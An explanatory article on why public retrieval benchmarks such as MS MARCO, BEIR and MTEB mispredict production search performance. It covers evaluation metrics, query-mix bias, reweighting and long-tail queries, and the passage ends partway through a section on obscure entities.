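# Why public retrieval benchmarks miss long-tail queries, noisy documents and production distribution shift

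## How retrieval benchmarks work and how web-scale search differs

A retrieval benchmark is a public set of documents, test queries and an answer key that researchers use to compare retrievers. A retriever is a system that takes a query and returns a ranked list of documents. Every web search engine contains at least one, and so does an AI assistant that looks things up before it answers. Engineers who need a retriever often start from a public leaderboard, which ranks models by their benchmark scores. Companies that run large search services object that the benchmarks leave out much of what makes their work hard: rare queries, messy documents, and traffic that changes after launch.

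### Test collections

Researchers call the data behind a benchmark a test collection. It has three parts: a corpus (the full set of documents the retriever searches), a list of queries, and relevance labels. Each label records a judgement of whether one document answers one query. In the file format described in Hugging Face's *Introducing MTEB v2* (2025), a label is a row with a query identifier, a document identifier and a score.

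The design goes back to the 1960s, when Cyril Cleverdon, librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, wanted to compare ways of indexing technical literature. He fixed a corpus of about 1,400 aeronautics papers, collected a couple of hundred questions from working researchers, recorded which papers answered each question, and tested every indexing method against the same record. Researchers still call this the Cranfield design. It is convenient because, once the labels exist, anyone can repeat the experiment without consulting users. But it assumes that the stored queries resemble the ones people will really ask, that the corpus resembles what they will search, and that the labels still hold on the day of use.

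Judges can check nearly every document in a collection of 1,400 papers, but not in a collection of a million. The usual solution is pooling, which became standard practice at TREC, the evaluation series that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1992. For each query, the organisers collect ranked lists from many retrievers, merge the top of each list (the first 100 documents, say) into one pool, and ask judges to label only that pool. By default, scoring treats the unjudged documents outside the pool as irrelevant, as the search-software company Elastic explains in *Evaluating search relevance part 1*, so any relevant documents the pool misses cause errors in the scores.

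### How a retriever ranks documents

*MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016) quotes a query that someone typed into Bing, "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada", and part of a passage that answers it. OSAP is Ontario's student aid programme, and the quoted line lists Canadian citizens, permanent residents and protected persons.

The standard word-matching method, BM25, scores a document d by adding up a contribution from each query word t:

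score = Σ idf(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / [f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length of d / average length)]

Here f is the number of times t occurs in d, and idf(t) is a weight that grows as fewer documents in the corpus contain t, so "osap" gets a large weight and "in" gets almost none. The constant k₁ limits how much repeated occurrences add to the score, and b sets how strongly the formula penalizes long documents. With k₁ = 0.9 and a document of average length, one occurrence of a word adds 1.0 times its weight and ten occurrences add only 1.74 times. The line about citizens and permanent residents shares no word with the OSAP query, so BM25 will find the passage only if the text around that line mentions OSAP or another query word.

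Dense retrieval tries to close this gap. An embedding model converts a text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and is trained to give texts with similar meanings nearby embeddings. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes the steps. The model computes a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) and combines these into one vector for the whole text, often by averaging. The retriever then ranks documents by the cosine of the angle between their vectors and the query's. A service can compute the document vectors in advance, but comparing the query with every one is still too slow once there are millions. Large services therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which checks only a small, well-chosen part of the index and so misses some true neighbours. Dense retrieval can also miss exact keyword matches, such as an unusual acronym,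 that BM25 would catch.

Many services therefore run both and merge the results, which is called hybrid retrieval. BM25 scores and cosines are on different scales, so a common merging rule, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only each document's rank. A document receives 1/(c + rank) from every list it appears in, and c is often 60. With c = 60, a document ranked first on one list and tenth on the other gets 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307. A document ranked third on both gets 2/63 = 0.0317 and places higher, because the rule favours documents that both lists rank well.

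### Scoring a ranking

Suppose a query has three relevant documents. Recall@k is the share of them that appear in the first k results. The other common measure, nDCG@10, looks only at the first ten results and gives more credit near the top: a relevant document at rank i earns 1/log₂(i + 1), and the total is divided by the best total that any ordering could reach. (Where labels have grades, the grade replaces the 1.)

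If retriever B places the three documents at ranks 2, 5 and 40, the first two contribute 0.63 and 0.39, and the third contributes nothing because it is outside the top ten, for a total of 1.02. A perfect ranking would score 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13, so nDCG@10 is 1.02/2.13, or 0.48. Retriever A does better at the top of the ranking but misses one document entirely.

| Retriever | Ranks of the three relevant documents | Recall@10 | Recall@1000 | nDCG@10 |
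|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, not in the first 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| B | 2, 5, 40 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

On nDCG@10 A wins easily, and on Recall@1000 B does. Nothing about the queries or the documents has changed between the two columns.

### MS MARCO, BEIR and MTEB

MS MARCO began as a Microsoft reading-comprehension dataset. Bajaj and colleagues sampled queries from Bing's logs and used a classifier to remove non-questions, including navigational queries, where the user wants a particular site. For each of the remaining 1,010,916 questions, Bing supplied about ten passages. Human editors wrote answers and marked the passages they had used. The 8,841,823 passages became a corpus for ranking, and the editors' marks became its relevance labels. Bajaj and colleagues warn that these labels are incomplete because the editors did not have to mark every good passage.

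The dataset's size made it a favourite for training retrievers, and researchers then tended to test on the data they had trained on. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) uses a harder, "zero-shot" test of how a retriever does on a collection it wasn't trained on. It combines 18 existing datasets covering nine kinds of task, including fact checking, biomedical search and finding duplicate questions. The corpora range from 3,633 documents to 14.9 million, and the test sets from 49 queries to 13,145. The version listed in MTEB's *Available Benchmarks* has 15 datasets. It adds MS MARCO and lacks four of the original 18: the tweets, two news collections, and BioASQ, which had the largest corpus.

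MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, is broader still. The original *MTEB* (2022) covered eight types of task, including retrieval, classification and clustering, in 112 languages. It has since grown into a family of benchmarks, and *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports that its leaderboard supports over 300 models. The current English version has 41 tasks, ten of them retrieval. To reduce the computation needed to run it, Enevoldsen and colleagues shrank the larger retrieval corpora. They kept the 250 documents per query that ranked highest across three retrievers and capped queries at 1,000, which brought the largest corpora down from over five million documents to at most 250,000. They found that this preserved the ranking of a representative set of models.

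Leaderboard scores are averaged in several steps. For a retrieval dataset, the software computes nDCG@10 for each query and takes the mean over queries. It then averages over datasets with equal weight, so in a BEIR average one of Touché's 49 queries affects the result about 200 times as much as one of Quora's 10,000. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) defines two averages for MTEB as a whole. Mean (Task) is the plain average over all tasks, while Mean (Task Type) averages within each type first and then across types. Enevoldsen and colleagues instead rank models by Borda count, a voting method in which each task's ranking of the models counts as one ballot. Model makers and other contributors run the tests and submit the results, and *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) describes how maintainers and other community members then review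 them.

The headline figure is therefore a poor measure of search performance. Retrieval makes up about a quarter of the English Mean (Task) and, because there are seven task types, a seventh of Mean (Task Type). In the multilingual results that Enevoldsen and colleagues published, multilingual-e5-large-instruct ranked first overall but scored 57.1 on retrieval, below the 58.3 of second-placed GritLM-7B. The retrieval column also includes tasks that matter little when choosing a retriever for a web search engine. Among the 18 retrieval tasks in the current multilingual version are WinoGrande, a set of common-sense puzzles about what a blank in a sentence refers to, and a test that hides a passkey in a long text.

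### From crawl to answer

A production service does most of the work on the OSAP query before anyone types it. A crawler follows links and downloads pages, and it has to keep returning because pages change or vanish. When Bajaj and colleagues went back for the full documents behind MS MARCO's passages, roughly 300,000 were no longer in Bing's index. The service then extracts text from the pages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this step for smaller systems that feed a language model. In these systems, software pulls clean text out of HTML, PDF and other formats, keeps details such as the address and the timestamp, and splits long documents into chunks, typically of up to 512 tokens. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, which the index stores. A hybrid service also keeps a word index for BM25.

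When the query arrives, the service may first rewrite it, perhaps by spelling out the acronym. First-stage retrieval then selects a batch of candidates, say a thousand out of a billion, and a slower model, the reranker, reorders them. Rerankers are often cross-encoders, which process the query and a passage together instead of comparing two precomputed vectors. This makes them more accurate but far too slow to run over a whole corpus. *MITRA* (2026), a search assistant for physics collaborations, separates retrieval from reranking for this reason. A person then sees a page of results, or a language model receives a handful of passages and writes an answer with citations, as in the pipeline that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

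A benchmark such as BEIR tests only a small part of this process. It uses text that has already been collected and extracted, and scores the list of results the retriever returns. If a crawler never reached Ontario's student aid page, or the extraction step lost the page's eligibility table, BEIR scores would not reflect the failure.

The pipeline is also why people who build the first stage care about Recall@1000. A reranker can lift a passage from rank 900 to rank 1, but it can't recover one that the first stage left out. The first stage's own ordering hardly matters, since the reranker will redo it. Retriever B in the table is therefore the better first stage, provided the reranker is good and the service can run it on enough candidates. Eslami, Gaiduk and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Pretrained Dense and Contextual Embeddings*, report recall at cutoffs up to 1,000 on their own tests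 for this reason.

Leaderboards still have decent reasons to use nDCG@10. People mostly look at the top results. Thakur and colleagues wanted one measure that was comparable across very different datasets, and they rejected recall because it ignores order. Recall at a small cutoff also depends heavily on how many relevant documents a query has. TREC-COVID, a BEIR dataset of papers on the coronavirus, averages 493.5 relevant documents per query, so even a perfect retriever would score about 2% on Recall@10 for a typical query.

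### The claim

Eslami and colleagues at Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, introduced the company's pplx-embed embedding models in a February 2026 report. They write that public benchmarks are useful but do not fully capture the challenges of web-scale retrieval, such as "long-tail queries, noisy documents, and distribution shifts in production". A long-tail query is one that occurs rarely in a service's traffic. A noisy document is one whose stored text is damaged, duplicated, padded or otherwise a poor representation of its content. Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of queries, documents or relevance in the test data and the mix in production.

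Perplexity makes this claim in one sentence, without a measurement or citation, and introduces its internal benchmarks in the next. The company sees real search traffic and is well placed to know what the public sets lack, but it also has models to promote. On MTEB's multilingual retrieval tasks, its larger model practically ties with Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-4B, scoring 69.66 to 69.60 on nDCG@10. On an internal English test, it leads by 88.2% to 83.1% on Recall@1000. Some of the difference between these results could come from the choice of measure rather than from rare queries or messy pages.

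Bajaj and colleagues made a similar criticism of the datasets available when they introduced MS MARCO. Most test sets, they argued, drew on clean sources such as Wikipedia, while real text is messy. MS MARCO was meant to fix this by using real Bing queries and web pages.

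## When a benchmark average predicts performance in use

A benchmark's average score can be a poor predictor of performance in use even when its queries come from real users, as MS MARCO's do. MS MARCO leaves out navigational queries, so often failing to find a named site doesn't lower a retriever's score, even though it would make the retriever much less useful in a web search engine.

A benchmark score is an average over queries, and a retriever scores higher on some groups of queries than on others. If the benchmark contains these groups in different proportions from a service's traffic, the average will be wrong for that service. A short formula gives the size of the error.

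### How the mix of queries biases an average

*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) provides evidence that retrievers do better on some groups of queries than on others, based on nine retrievers and 30 datasets, 13 of them from BEIR. An automatic classifier sorted the queries into eight types, and a statistical model estimated nDCG@10 for each type (given here on a scale of 0 to 100), adjusting for the difficulty of each dataset and query. The embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 55.1 on comparisons and 40.8 on requests for instructions. ReasonEmbed, a model built for queries that take reasoning to answer, ranged from 29.3 on keyword searches and other non-questions to 0.2 on requests for instructions.

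Whether the proportions differ depends on the service. In those 30 datasets, 37.4% of queries ask for a fact and 6.4% ask how to do something. A software company's help desk presumably gets far more how-to questions than that. In *Coverage Not Averages*, a blog post from the data company Scale AI, Klearman, Revutchi and Garg (2026) describe tuning a customer's search system on curated question-and-answer pairs, written with the customer's help, until it scored very well. When people began to try the system, their queries were unlike the test set. The post does not report how much worse the system performed on those queries.

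Suppose that a group makes up a share v of the benchmark's queries and a share w of the service's, and that the retriever's average score on the group is s. *Coverage, Not Averages* (Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind the post, derives the error in three steps, with each sum running over all the groups:

average in use = Σ w × s

expected benchmark average = Σ v × s

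bias = Σ (v − w) × s

Take two systems, A and B, and two groups, common queries and rare ones (however a service defines them).

| System | Score on common queries | Score on rare queries | Average with 90% common | Average with 40% common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

A scores higher than B on a benchmark with 90% common queries, 0.85 to 0.78, but B scores higher in a service where only 40% of queries are common, 0.68 to 0.60. The benchmark average is too high for both systems, with a bias of (0.9 − 0.4) × 0.90 + (0.1 − 0.6) × 0.40 = 0.25 for A and 0.10 for B. A scores higher only when common queries make up more than two-thirds of the traffic.

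With two groups, the bias is the difference between one group's share of the benchmark and its share in use, times the difference between the retriever's scores on the two groups. For A, that is 0.5 × 0.5. The bias disappears if the shares match. It also disappears if the retriever does equally well on both groups, even when the shares differ.

Adding queries from the same source does not reduce the bias. It reduces only the random error, which is the standard deviation of the per-query scores divided by the square root of the number of queries. Klearman and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.31 for a dense retriever on NFCorpus, a BEIR dataset of 3,633 medical documents with 323 test queries. That makes the random error about 0.017, and a hundred times as many queries would cut it to 0.0017. But v, w and s would not change, and neither would the bias. Bootstrapping, a common way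 to put a confidence interval on a score, cannot reveal this bias because it redraws queries at random from the benchmark itself.

Adding datasets may not help either. *Position* (2026), a paper on state-of-the-art claims in machine learning, points out that averaging over more tasks makes a ranking more stable only if the tasks provide independent evidence. Tasks in the same benchmark often share data sources and design choices.

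### Level, ranking and choice

People draw three kinds of conclusion from a benchmark average: level (this retriever will score 0.85), ranking (these twenty retrievers come in this order) and choice (this service should use A).

The level is the most fragile, because any mismatch in shares changes it unless the errors from different groups cancel. A ranking depends only on the gap between two systems, and the bias in that gap is the sum over groups of (v − w) × (A's score − B's score). If A leads B by the same amount in every group, the sum is zero, because the shares in each mix add up to 1. If A leads in every group but by varying amounts, the mix affects the size of the lead but not the order. Changing the mix can reverse the order only if each system leads in at least one group, as in the example, where A leads by 0.10 on common queries and trails by 0.20 on rare ones.

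Choosing a retriever doesn't require the whole ranking to be right. A swap between 14th and 15th place doesn't affect the choice, but a mistake at the top matters if the systems differ much in use. The service in the example loses 0.08 by picking A. A ranking can also look stable while its winner changes. *BenchScope* (2026) gives an example in which removing one of six benchmarks left a ranking of language models nearly intact. Kendall's τ, which measures how well the order of pairs is preserved, was 0.946, meaning that about 97% of pairs kept their order. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth.

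### Reweighting by real shares

A team that knows each group's share of its real traffic can correct the benchmark average without labelling anything new. It multiplies each group's benchmark score by that share and adds up the results. For A, this gives 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.60, the correct average for its real traffic, compared with the original benchmark average of 0.85.

Hong, Troynikov and colleagues, in *Generative Benchmarking*, a report from the database company Chroma, started with 2,003 distinct queries from a support bot run by Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers. To save labour, they examined only 693 by hand and used weighting to account for the rest. They chose just over half of the 693 to represent 72 clusters of similar queries.

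Reweighting makes the estimate noisier. Suppose the benchmark has 900 common and 100 rare queries, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group. The plain average has a standard error of about 0.009. Reweighting raises this to 0.018 because the 100 rare queries now carry 60% of the weight.

Reweighting doesn't work if the benchmark has no rare queries, because there is no rare-query score to multiply by 0.6. Dropping the group and rescaling the other weights amounts to assuming that A would also score 0.90 on rare queries. A's average in use could be anywhere from 0.36, if it fails on every rare query, to 0.96, if it handles every one perfectly, and testing it on more common queries would not narrow that range.

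The method also assumes that a group's score carries over from the benchmark to the service. Let r be the retriever's score on a group in actual use. The total error is then

Σ (v − w) × s + Σ w × (s − r)

and reweighting removes only the first sum. If A scores 0.40 on the benchmark's rare queries, over clean text, but 0.30 on the service's, over messy pages, its reweighted average will be 0.06 too high no matter how accurate the shares are.

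### Scale AI's study of topic coverage

In an April 2026 paper, Klearman and colleagues set out to show that popular benchmarks have gaps of this kind. They examined three BEIR datasets: NFCorpus, FiQA (finance questions) and SciDocs (scientific papers). Their main groups are subjects, which they derived from the documents, not the queries.

They first used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to extract the key entities from each document, such as diseases, methods and organisations, with a short description of each. Merging duplicates left about 24,000 entities for NFCorpus. They then computed an embedding for each entity and linked it to up to 50 of its nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.5. The Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups of densely linked nodes, divided this network into clusters, 326 for NFCorpus. One cluster covers fruit juices and their health effects,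 with entities such as cranberry juice, smoothies and bladder infections. A document belongs to every cluster that contains one of its entities.

The test queries are spread very unevenly over these clusters. Twenty-six clusters together hold 17.3% of the documents but get 1.1% of the queries. Immune cells and their functions are the subject of 122 documents and one query. Tumour biology accounts for roughly 30% of all queries, according to the blog post by Klearman and colleagues.

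Entities from the test queries appear in 50.9% of the clusters in NFCorpus, 60.9% in FiQA and 89.2% in SciDocs. The paper's summary that existing benchmarks leave 40–50% of semantic regions untested therefore does not fit SciDocs. The NFCorpus figure is also uncertain, because one table lists 182 clusters with no queries, while an appendix lists 42, or 11.3% of the total.

To fill the gaps, a language model wrote new queries from selected documents. BM25 and dense retrieval supplied candidate answers, and a language model judged which ones were relevant. The new NFCorpus set covered 90.3% of the clusters with a similar number of queries.

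The researchers also tested whether the weighting can change which model looks better, comparing OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small with Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 on 1,000 resampled versions of the NFCorpus test. OpenAI's model scored higher in 32.2% of them when every query counted equally, and in 63.3% when every cluster counted equally.

So changing only the weights reversed the favourite, but the two models are nearly tied under both rules. A win rate of 32.2% is roughly what one would expect from a model half a standard error behind, and 63.3% from one a third of a standard error ahead. Near-ties also change places easily for other reasons. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) describes a test that added retrievers one at a time to a pool of judged results, in 500 random orders per dataset. On FiQA, one pair changed places in 53.8% of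 the orders, but their final scores differed by only 0.000014. No pair more than 0.001 apart ever changed places. A team that picked the worse of Scale's two models would probably lose little on average, though it might lose more on particular subjects.

A larger difficulty is that w in the bias formula stands for a subject's share of user demand, which is not the same as its share of the documents. Klearman and colleagues have no demand data. They accept that the real shares are often unknown, so they recommend reporting each cluster's score separately. But they still judge coverage by comparing queries with documents. The justification in the blog post is an assertion that users "ask questions across the full intent space of the corpus".

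The untested clusters make that doubtful. Most of them concern research methods, including Cox regression and hazard ratios (470 documents), dietary questionnaires (192) and healthy human participants (155). Nutrition papers mention these because researchers use them to study nutrition, but someone who wants to know whether cranberry juice prevents bladder infections may never search for them. The gap could be serious for a service used by statisticians, but document counts don't identify the users. Weighting every cluster equally would not reflect real demand any better, since immune cells, with one query, would count as much as tumour biology.

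Retrievers can also do well on subjects that a benchmark doesn't test. The researchers wrote synthetic queries for two such subjects. On cancer cell lines, dense retrieval scored 0.795 and BM25 scored 0.854. On statistical methods, the scores were 0.365 and 0.336. The researchers treat statistical methods as a blind spot, but BM25's score there is still higher than the 0.314 that *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* reports for BM25 on NFCorpus as a whole. The comparison is rough because Hong and colleagues found that synthetic queries often match their target document more specifically than the original queries do, which raises scores.

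Subject also accounts for little of the variation between queries. For dense retrieval on NFCorpus, the standard deviation of nDCG@10 is 0.31 overall and 0.29 within clusters, so the clusters explain about an eighth of the variance. The overlap between a query's clusters and those of its relevant documents is a better predictor. It explains 23.5% of the variance in Recall@100, which averages 0.60 for queries with high overlap and 0.25 for those with low overlap. Having the wrong proportion of queries worded unlike their answers may bias a benchmark's average more than missing a subject would.

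### Whether rankings hold when the mix changes

Most teams use benchmarks to compare retrievers, so inaccurate scores may do little harm. If the same retrievers rank highest whatever the mix, it hardly matters that A's score is 0.25 too high. Hong and colleagues defend their generated queries on these grounds. On a set of Wikipedia passages, all five embedding models had higher Recall@1 with the generated queries than with the original ones, but their ranking did not change.

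Good evidence shows that rankings stay similar under some changes to a test. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) compared the ranking of 19 models on 13 BEIR datasets with their ranking on much smaller versions of the same datasets. The 95% interval for Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, ran from 0.88 to 0.997. However, the smaller sets draw on the same sources as the large ones, so this mainly tests the effect of random error. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (2025) also reports correlations of about 0.89 to 0.97 between system results in web-search tests on data from different months of 2023.

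Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings*, grouped MTEB datasets on which models had almost the same pattern of scores, kept one dataset from each group, and ranked the models again. They judged retrieval rankings stable in four of the five languages they studied. But the 16 English retrieval datasets fell into 13 groups, so each new selection left out only three datasets. Leaving those out should change the ranking little, because models scored almost the same way on datasets that stayed.

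A harder test is to use a different kind of query. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* evaluates its nine retrievers on both BEIR and BRIGHT, which allows this comparison. BRIGHT consists of long questions that take reasoning to match to an answer. Many come from Stack Exchange forums, and others are about coding or mathematics.

| Retriever | BEIR average | BEIR rank | BRIGHT average | BRIGHT rank |
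|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 64.9 | 1 | 22.7 | 6 |
| GTE | 62.8 | 2 | 23.3 | 5 |
| Linq | 62.2 | 3 | 24.2 | 4 |
| DIVER | 53.5 | 4 | 29.0 | 2 |
| ReasonIR | 52.7 | 5 | 24.3 | 3 |
| BGE-M3 | 50.3 | 6 | 12.2 | 9 |
| ReasonEmbed | 48.3 | 7 | 37.9 | 1 |
| Contriever | 47.3 | 8 | 15.0 | 7 |
| BM25 | 42.0 | 9 | 14.5 | 8 |

Within BEIR, the rankings are fairly stable. Qwen3, GTE and Linq take the top three places outright on eight of the 13 datasets. They also have the three highest estimated scores on each of the eight query types, so no reweighting of those types could rank another retriever above them. The winner varies more by dataset. Qwen3 wins six datasets, and GTE and Linq win three each. BM25 ranks last on average but wins the argument-retrieval dataset Touché by 44.4 to 35.7.

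Model rankings on BEIR and BRIGHT are only weakly correlated (0.25). Qwen3 leads ReasonEmbed by 16.6 points on BEIR and trails it by 15.2 on BRIGHT. If traffic were a mix of BEIR-like and BRIGHT-like queries, and each benchmark average represented performance on its type, ReasonEmbed would overtake Qwen3 once BRIGHT-like queries made up about 52% of the traffic. A general search engine is unlikely to get that large a share, but an assistant for technical questions might.

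*ReLE* (2026), a study of Chinese language models, suggests that rankings change little under reweighting when a single underlying ability largely determines the scores. That seems true of general-purpose retrievers on BEIR, but not of a field that includes specialists such as ReasonEmbed.

Evidence from specialised data is weaker than its conclusions suggest. A jxnl.co write-up (2025) of a talk about Chroma's work with Weights & Biases reports that the ranking of embedding models on the company's data contradicted MTEB's, but the comparison involved only a handful of models. *Do We Need Domain-Specific Embedding Models?* (2024) found no significant correlation between model rankings on MTEB and on a finance benchmark (p = 0.62 for retrieval). This doesn't show that the rankings are unrelated, because a comparison of few models can miss a real correlation. A later comparison of the two benchmarks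 in *FinMTEB* (Tang and Yang, 2025) used seven models, and with seven a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant. Tang and Yang also found that the domain generally accounted for more of the variation in scores than the model did, but finance text could lower every model's score equally without changing their order.

Some decisions depend on a retriever's absolute score, even when the benchmark's ranking is reliable. A team deciding whether its search is good enough to launch, or whether to pay for a reranker, needs to know whether the retriever will score 0.85 or 0.60, and knowing that it beats the alternatives will not help.

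## Long-tail queries

The worked example in the last section divided queries into common and rare, and left each service to decide which were rare. If a service sorts last month's query strings by frequency, a few strings at the top make up a large part of the traffic. The rest form a very long tail of strings that occurred once or twice, which gives long-tail queries their name. Whether a query counts as long-tail depends on the service and the period. Students on an Ontario university's website search for "osap" every day, while hardly anyone does on a German university's. "Christmas opening hours" is rare in July. A service also needs a cutoff, such as fewer than five occurrences in 30 days, and a rule on whether strings that differ only in capitals or punctuation count as the same.

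### Four uses of the term

People also use "long tail" for questions about little-known people, places and works, for misspelled or fragmentary queries, and for queries on which retrievers do badly. A query can be any of these without being rare. The frequencies in this table are fairly safe guesses.

| Query | Rare string? | Obscure entity? | Misspelled or fragmentary? | Hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
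| "just got my PR card, would osap still give me money" | Yes | No | No | Not very |
| "where was arve furset born" | Yes | Yes | No | For some retrievers |
| "facebok" | No | No | Yes | No |
| "is coffee bad for you" | No | No | No | Yes |

The new permanent resident with the PR card is asking a common question, perhaps in words nobody has used before, and any page on OSAP eligibility will answer it. So many people type "Facebok" that the misspelling is itself a common query. The coffee question is common but hard, because thousands of pages match it in words and meaning, many contradict each other, and a retriever has to rank the best ten first.

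Few people search for the birthplace of the Norwegian musician Arve Furset, but an obscure entity can become a common query overnight. After a reserve goalkeeper saves a penalty in a cup final, a million people may look for the player's Wikipedia page, which almost no other pages may link to.

Researchers outside the search companies seldom have the logs needed to count how often each query occurs, so most published work on the "long tail" studies obscure entities or hard queries rather than infrequent ones.

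### How much traffic is new

The best-known estimate of how many searches are new comes from Udi Manber, then a Google vice-president of engineering. In June 2007 he said that Google had never seen 20–25% of the day's queries before, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *A Quarter of Google Searches Are Never Seen Before* (2007). Google soon called this a ballpark estimate. Google's Matt Cutts clarified that 20–25% of a day's queries would be new compared with those from the previous month or so, according to Schwartz's *That 25% New Queries Figure?*.

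Google's figure for the share of queries it had never seen before became 15% in 2013, and the company repeated it in 2017, 2018 and 2022, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022). Most recently, Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search* reports that Google's John Mueller told an audience in New York that the share was still around 15% whenever Google recalculated it, although he had expected language models to raise it. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, according to Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year*, so 15% would be about two billion new queries a day.

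The fall from 20–25% to 15% may reflect a longer comparison period rather than more repetitive searching. Cutts compared one day's queries with those from roughly the month before. Google later said that these searches "have never been searched before", which suggests a longer record, and a longer record leaves fewer queries unseen. None of these statements includes the method used to calculate the figures.

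It is also unclear whether the 15% includes AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Google reports that early testers' queries were two to three times as long as traditional ones, and longer queries repeat less often. *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* (Mohan, 2026) reports that AI Mode now has more than a billion monthly users, so including it should raise the figure noticeably.

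The tail includes both new queries and rare repeated ones, such as a string that occurred twice last month.

### Estimating the share from a sample

A smaller service can estimate its own figure with a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. In a sample of N queries, let n₁ be the number of strings that occur exactly once. The chance that the next query is one the sample does not contain is then about

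n₁ / N

If a sample of 10,000 queries has 6,000 of these singletons, the chance is about 60%.

In a sample of 10,000 queries where 6,000 occur only once, a query picked at random has a 0.6 probability of not matching any of the other 9,999. The next query to arrive, if it comes from the same traffic, is also a random query compared with about 10,000 others, so the probability that it is new is also about 0.6.

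The algebra gives the same result. Let p be the probability that a query is some particular string. The chance that the next query is that string, and that all N earlier queries missed it, is p(1 − p)^N. Adding this up over all strings gives

chance of an unseen query = Σ p(1 − p)^N

The expected number of strings that occur exactly once is Σ N × p(1 − p)^(N − 1), and dividing by N gives

expected n₁ / N = Σ p(1 − p)^(N − 1)

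The terms of the two sums differ only by a factor of (1 − p), which is almost 1 for a rare string. For a common string, both terms are almost zero.

With 10,000 independent queries, the estimate's standard error is less than one percentage point. Larger errors occur when queries are not independent or their distribution changes. A user who reloads a results page four times turns a singleton into a string with five occurrences, which lowers the estimate, so it makes sense to count each string once per session. A big news story brings in strings that nobody could have predicted from earlier samples.

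The estimate also depends on the size of the sample. In a log of ten million queries, many of the 6,000 singletons would repeat, and the share of unseen queries would fall. A company's support bot can therefore get 60% new queries while Google gets 15%, even if its users' queries are no more varied. For the same reason, a singleton in a small sample may not be rare. A string that makes up one in 10,000 Google searches would appear about once in a sample of 10,000, but people would type it about 1.4 million times a day.

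### How benchmarks lose rare queries

Even a small test set can contain many rare queries. If 60% of a service's queries are rare, a random sample of 300 will contain about 180 rare ones. But rare queries have little in common with each other, so the test set has only a few of any one kind. A kind that makes up 5% of traffic would supply about 16 queries in a test set the size of NFCorpus, which has 323. With NFCorpus's standard deviation of 0.31, the standard error for that kind would be about 0.08, too large to separate two good retrievers.

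Sampling can even give the tail too much weight. Suppose that in a sample of 10,000 queries, 6,000 appear only once and the other 4,000 are repeats of 500 strings. If a benchmark builder removes duplicates before sampling, singletons make up 92% of the remaining 6,500 strings, although they are only 60% of the traffic.

Filtering also removes long-tail queries from benchmarks. MS MARCO's filter for non-questions would drop a fragment such as "osap newcomer", however often people typed it. Natural Questions, a 2019 dataset of Google queries that is part of BEIR, includes only queries of at least eight words that several people entered within a short period, which excludes any query that only one person typed. Each query also had to return a Wikipedia page in Google's top five results. The resulting dataset leans towards famous subjects. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), a study of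 what language models remember, describes datasets such as Natural Questions as often dominated by very popular entities.

Benchmarks also have to drop queries that nothing in the corpus answers, because Recall@k would be zero divided by zero. Rare queries seem more likely to have no answer in the corpus. A production service still has to respond when a query has no answer there, ideally by showing that it found no good results.

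Other BEIR datasets have no underlying query log. In two of the three fact-checking sets, for example, annotators wrote the claims that serve as queries, so there is no query frequency to measure. In LoTTE (Long-Tail Topic-stratified Evaluation), "long-tail" refers to specialised topics discussed on Stack Exchange forums rather than to query frequency. One of its two kinds of query comes from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which tend to be queries that many people type.

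An unfiltered log would have gaps too. Killingback and Zamani (2025), in *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks*, argue that queries taken from existing search engines are mostly ones that users expect those engines to handle. They don't measure this, but there are signs that they are right. People who half-remember a film post long descriptions on dedicated forums instead of typing them into a search box. The longer queries in AI Mode also suggest that people ask for more once they believe a system can handle it. If so, an older engine's log is a poor guide to the queries a more capable engine will receive.

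### Obscure entities

Entities are the best-studied part of the subject because Wikipedia provides public measures of obscurity. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) built EntityQuestions by using 24 templates, such as "Where was [E] born?", to turn facts from the public database Wikidata into questions. They measured top-20 accuracy, the share of questions for which at least one of the first 20 retrieved passages contains the answer.

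On Natural Questions, DPR, an early dense retriever, beat BM25 by 80.1% to 64.4%. On EntityQuestions it lost by 49.7% to 72.0%, and on the birthplace questions by 25.4% to 75.3%. DPR did much better on entities with many incoming Wikipedia links than on those with few, while BM25 was less sensitive to the number of links.

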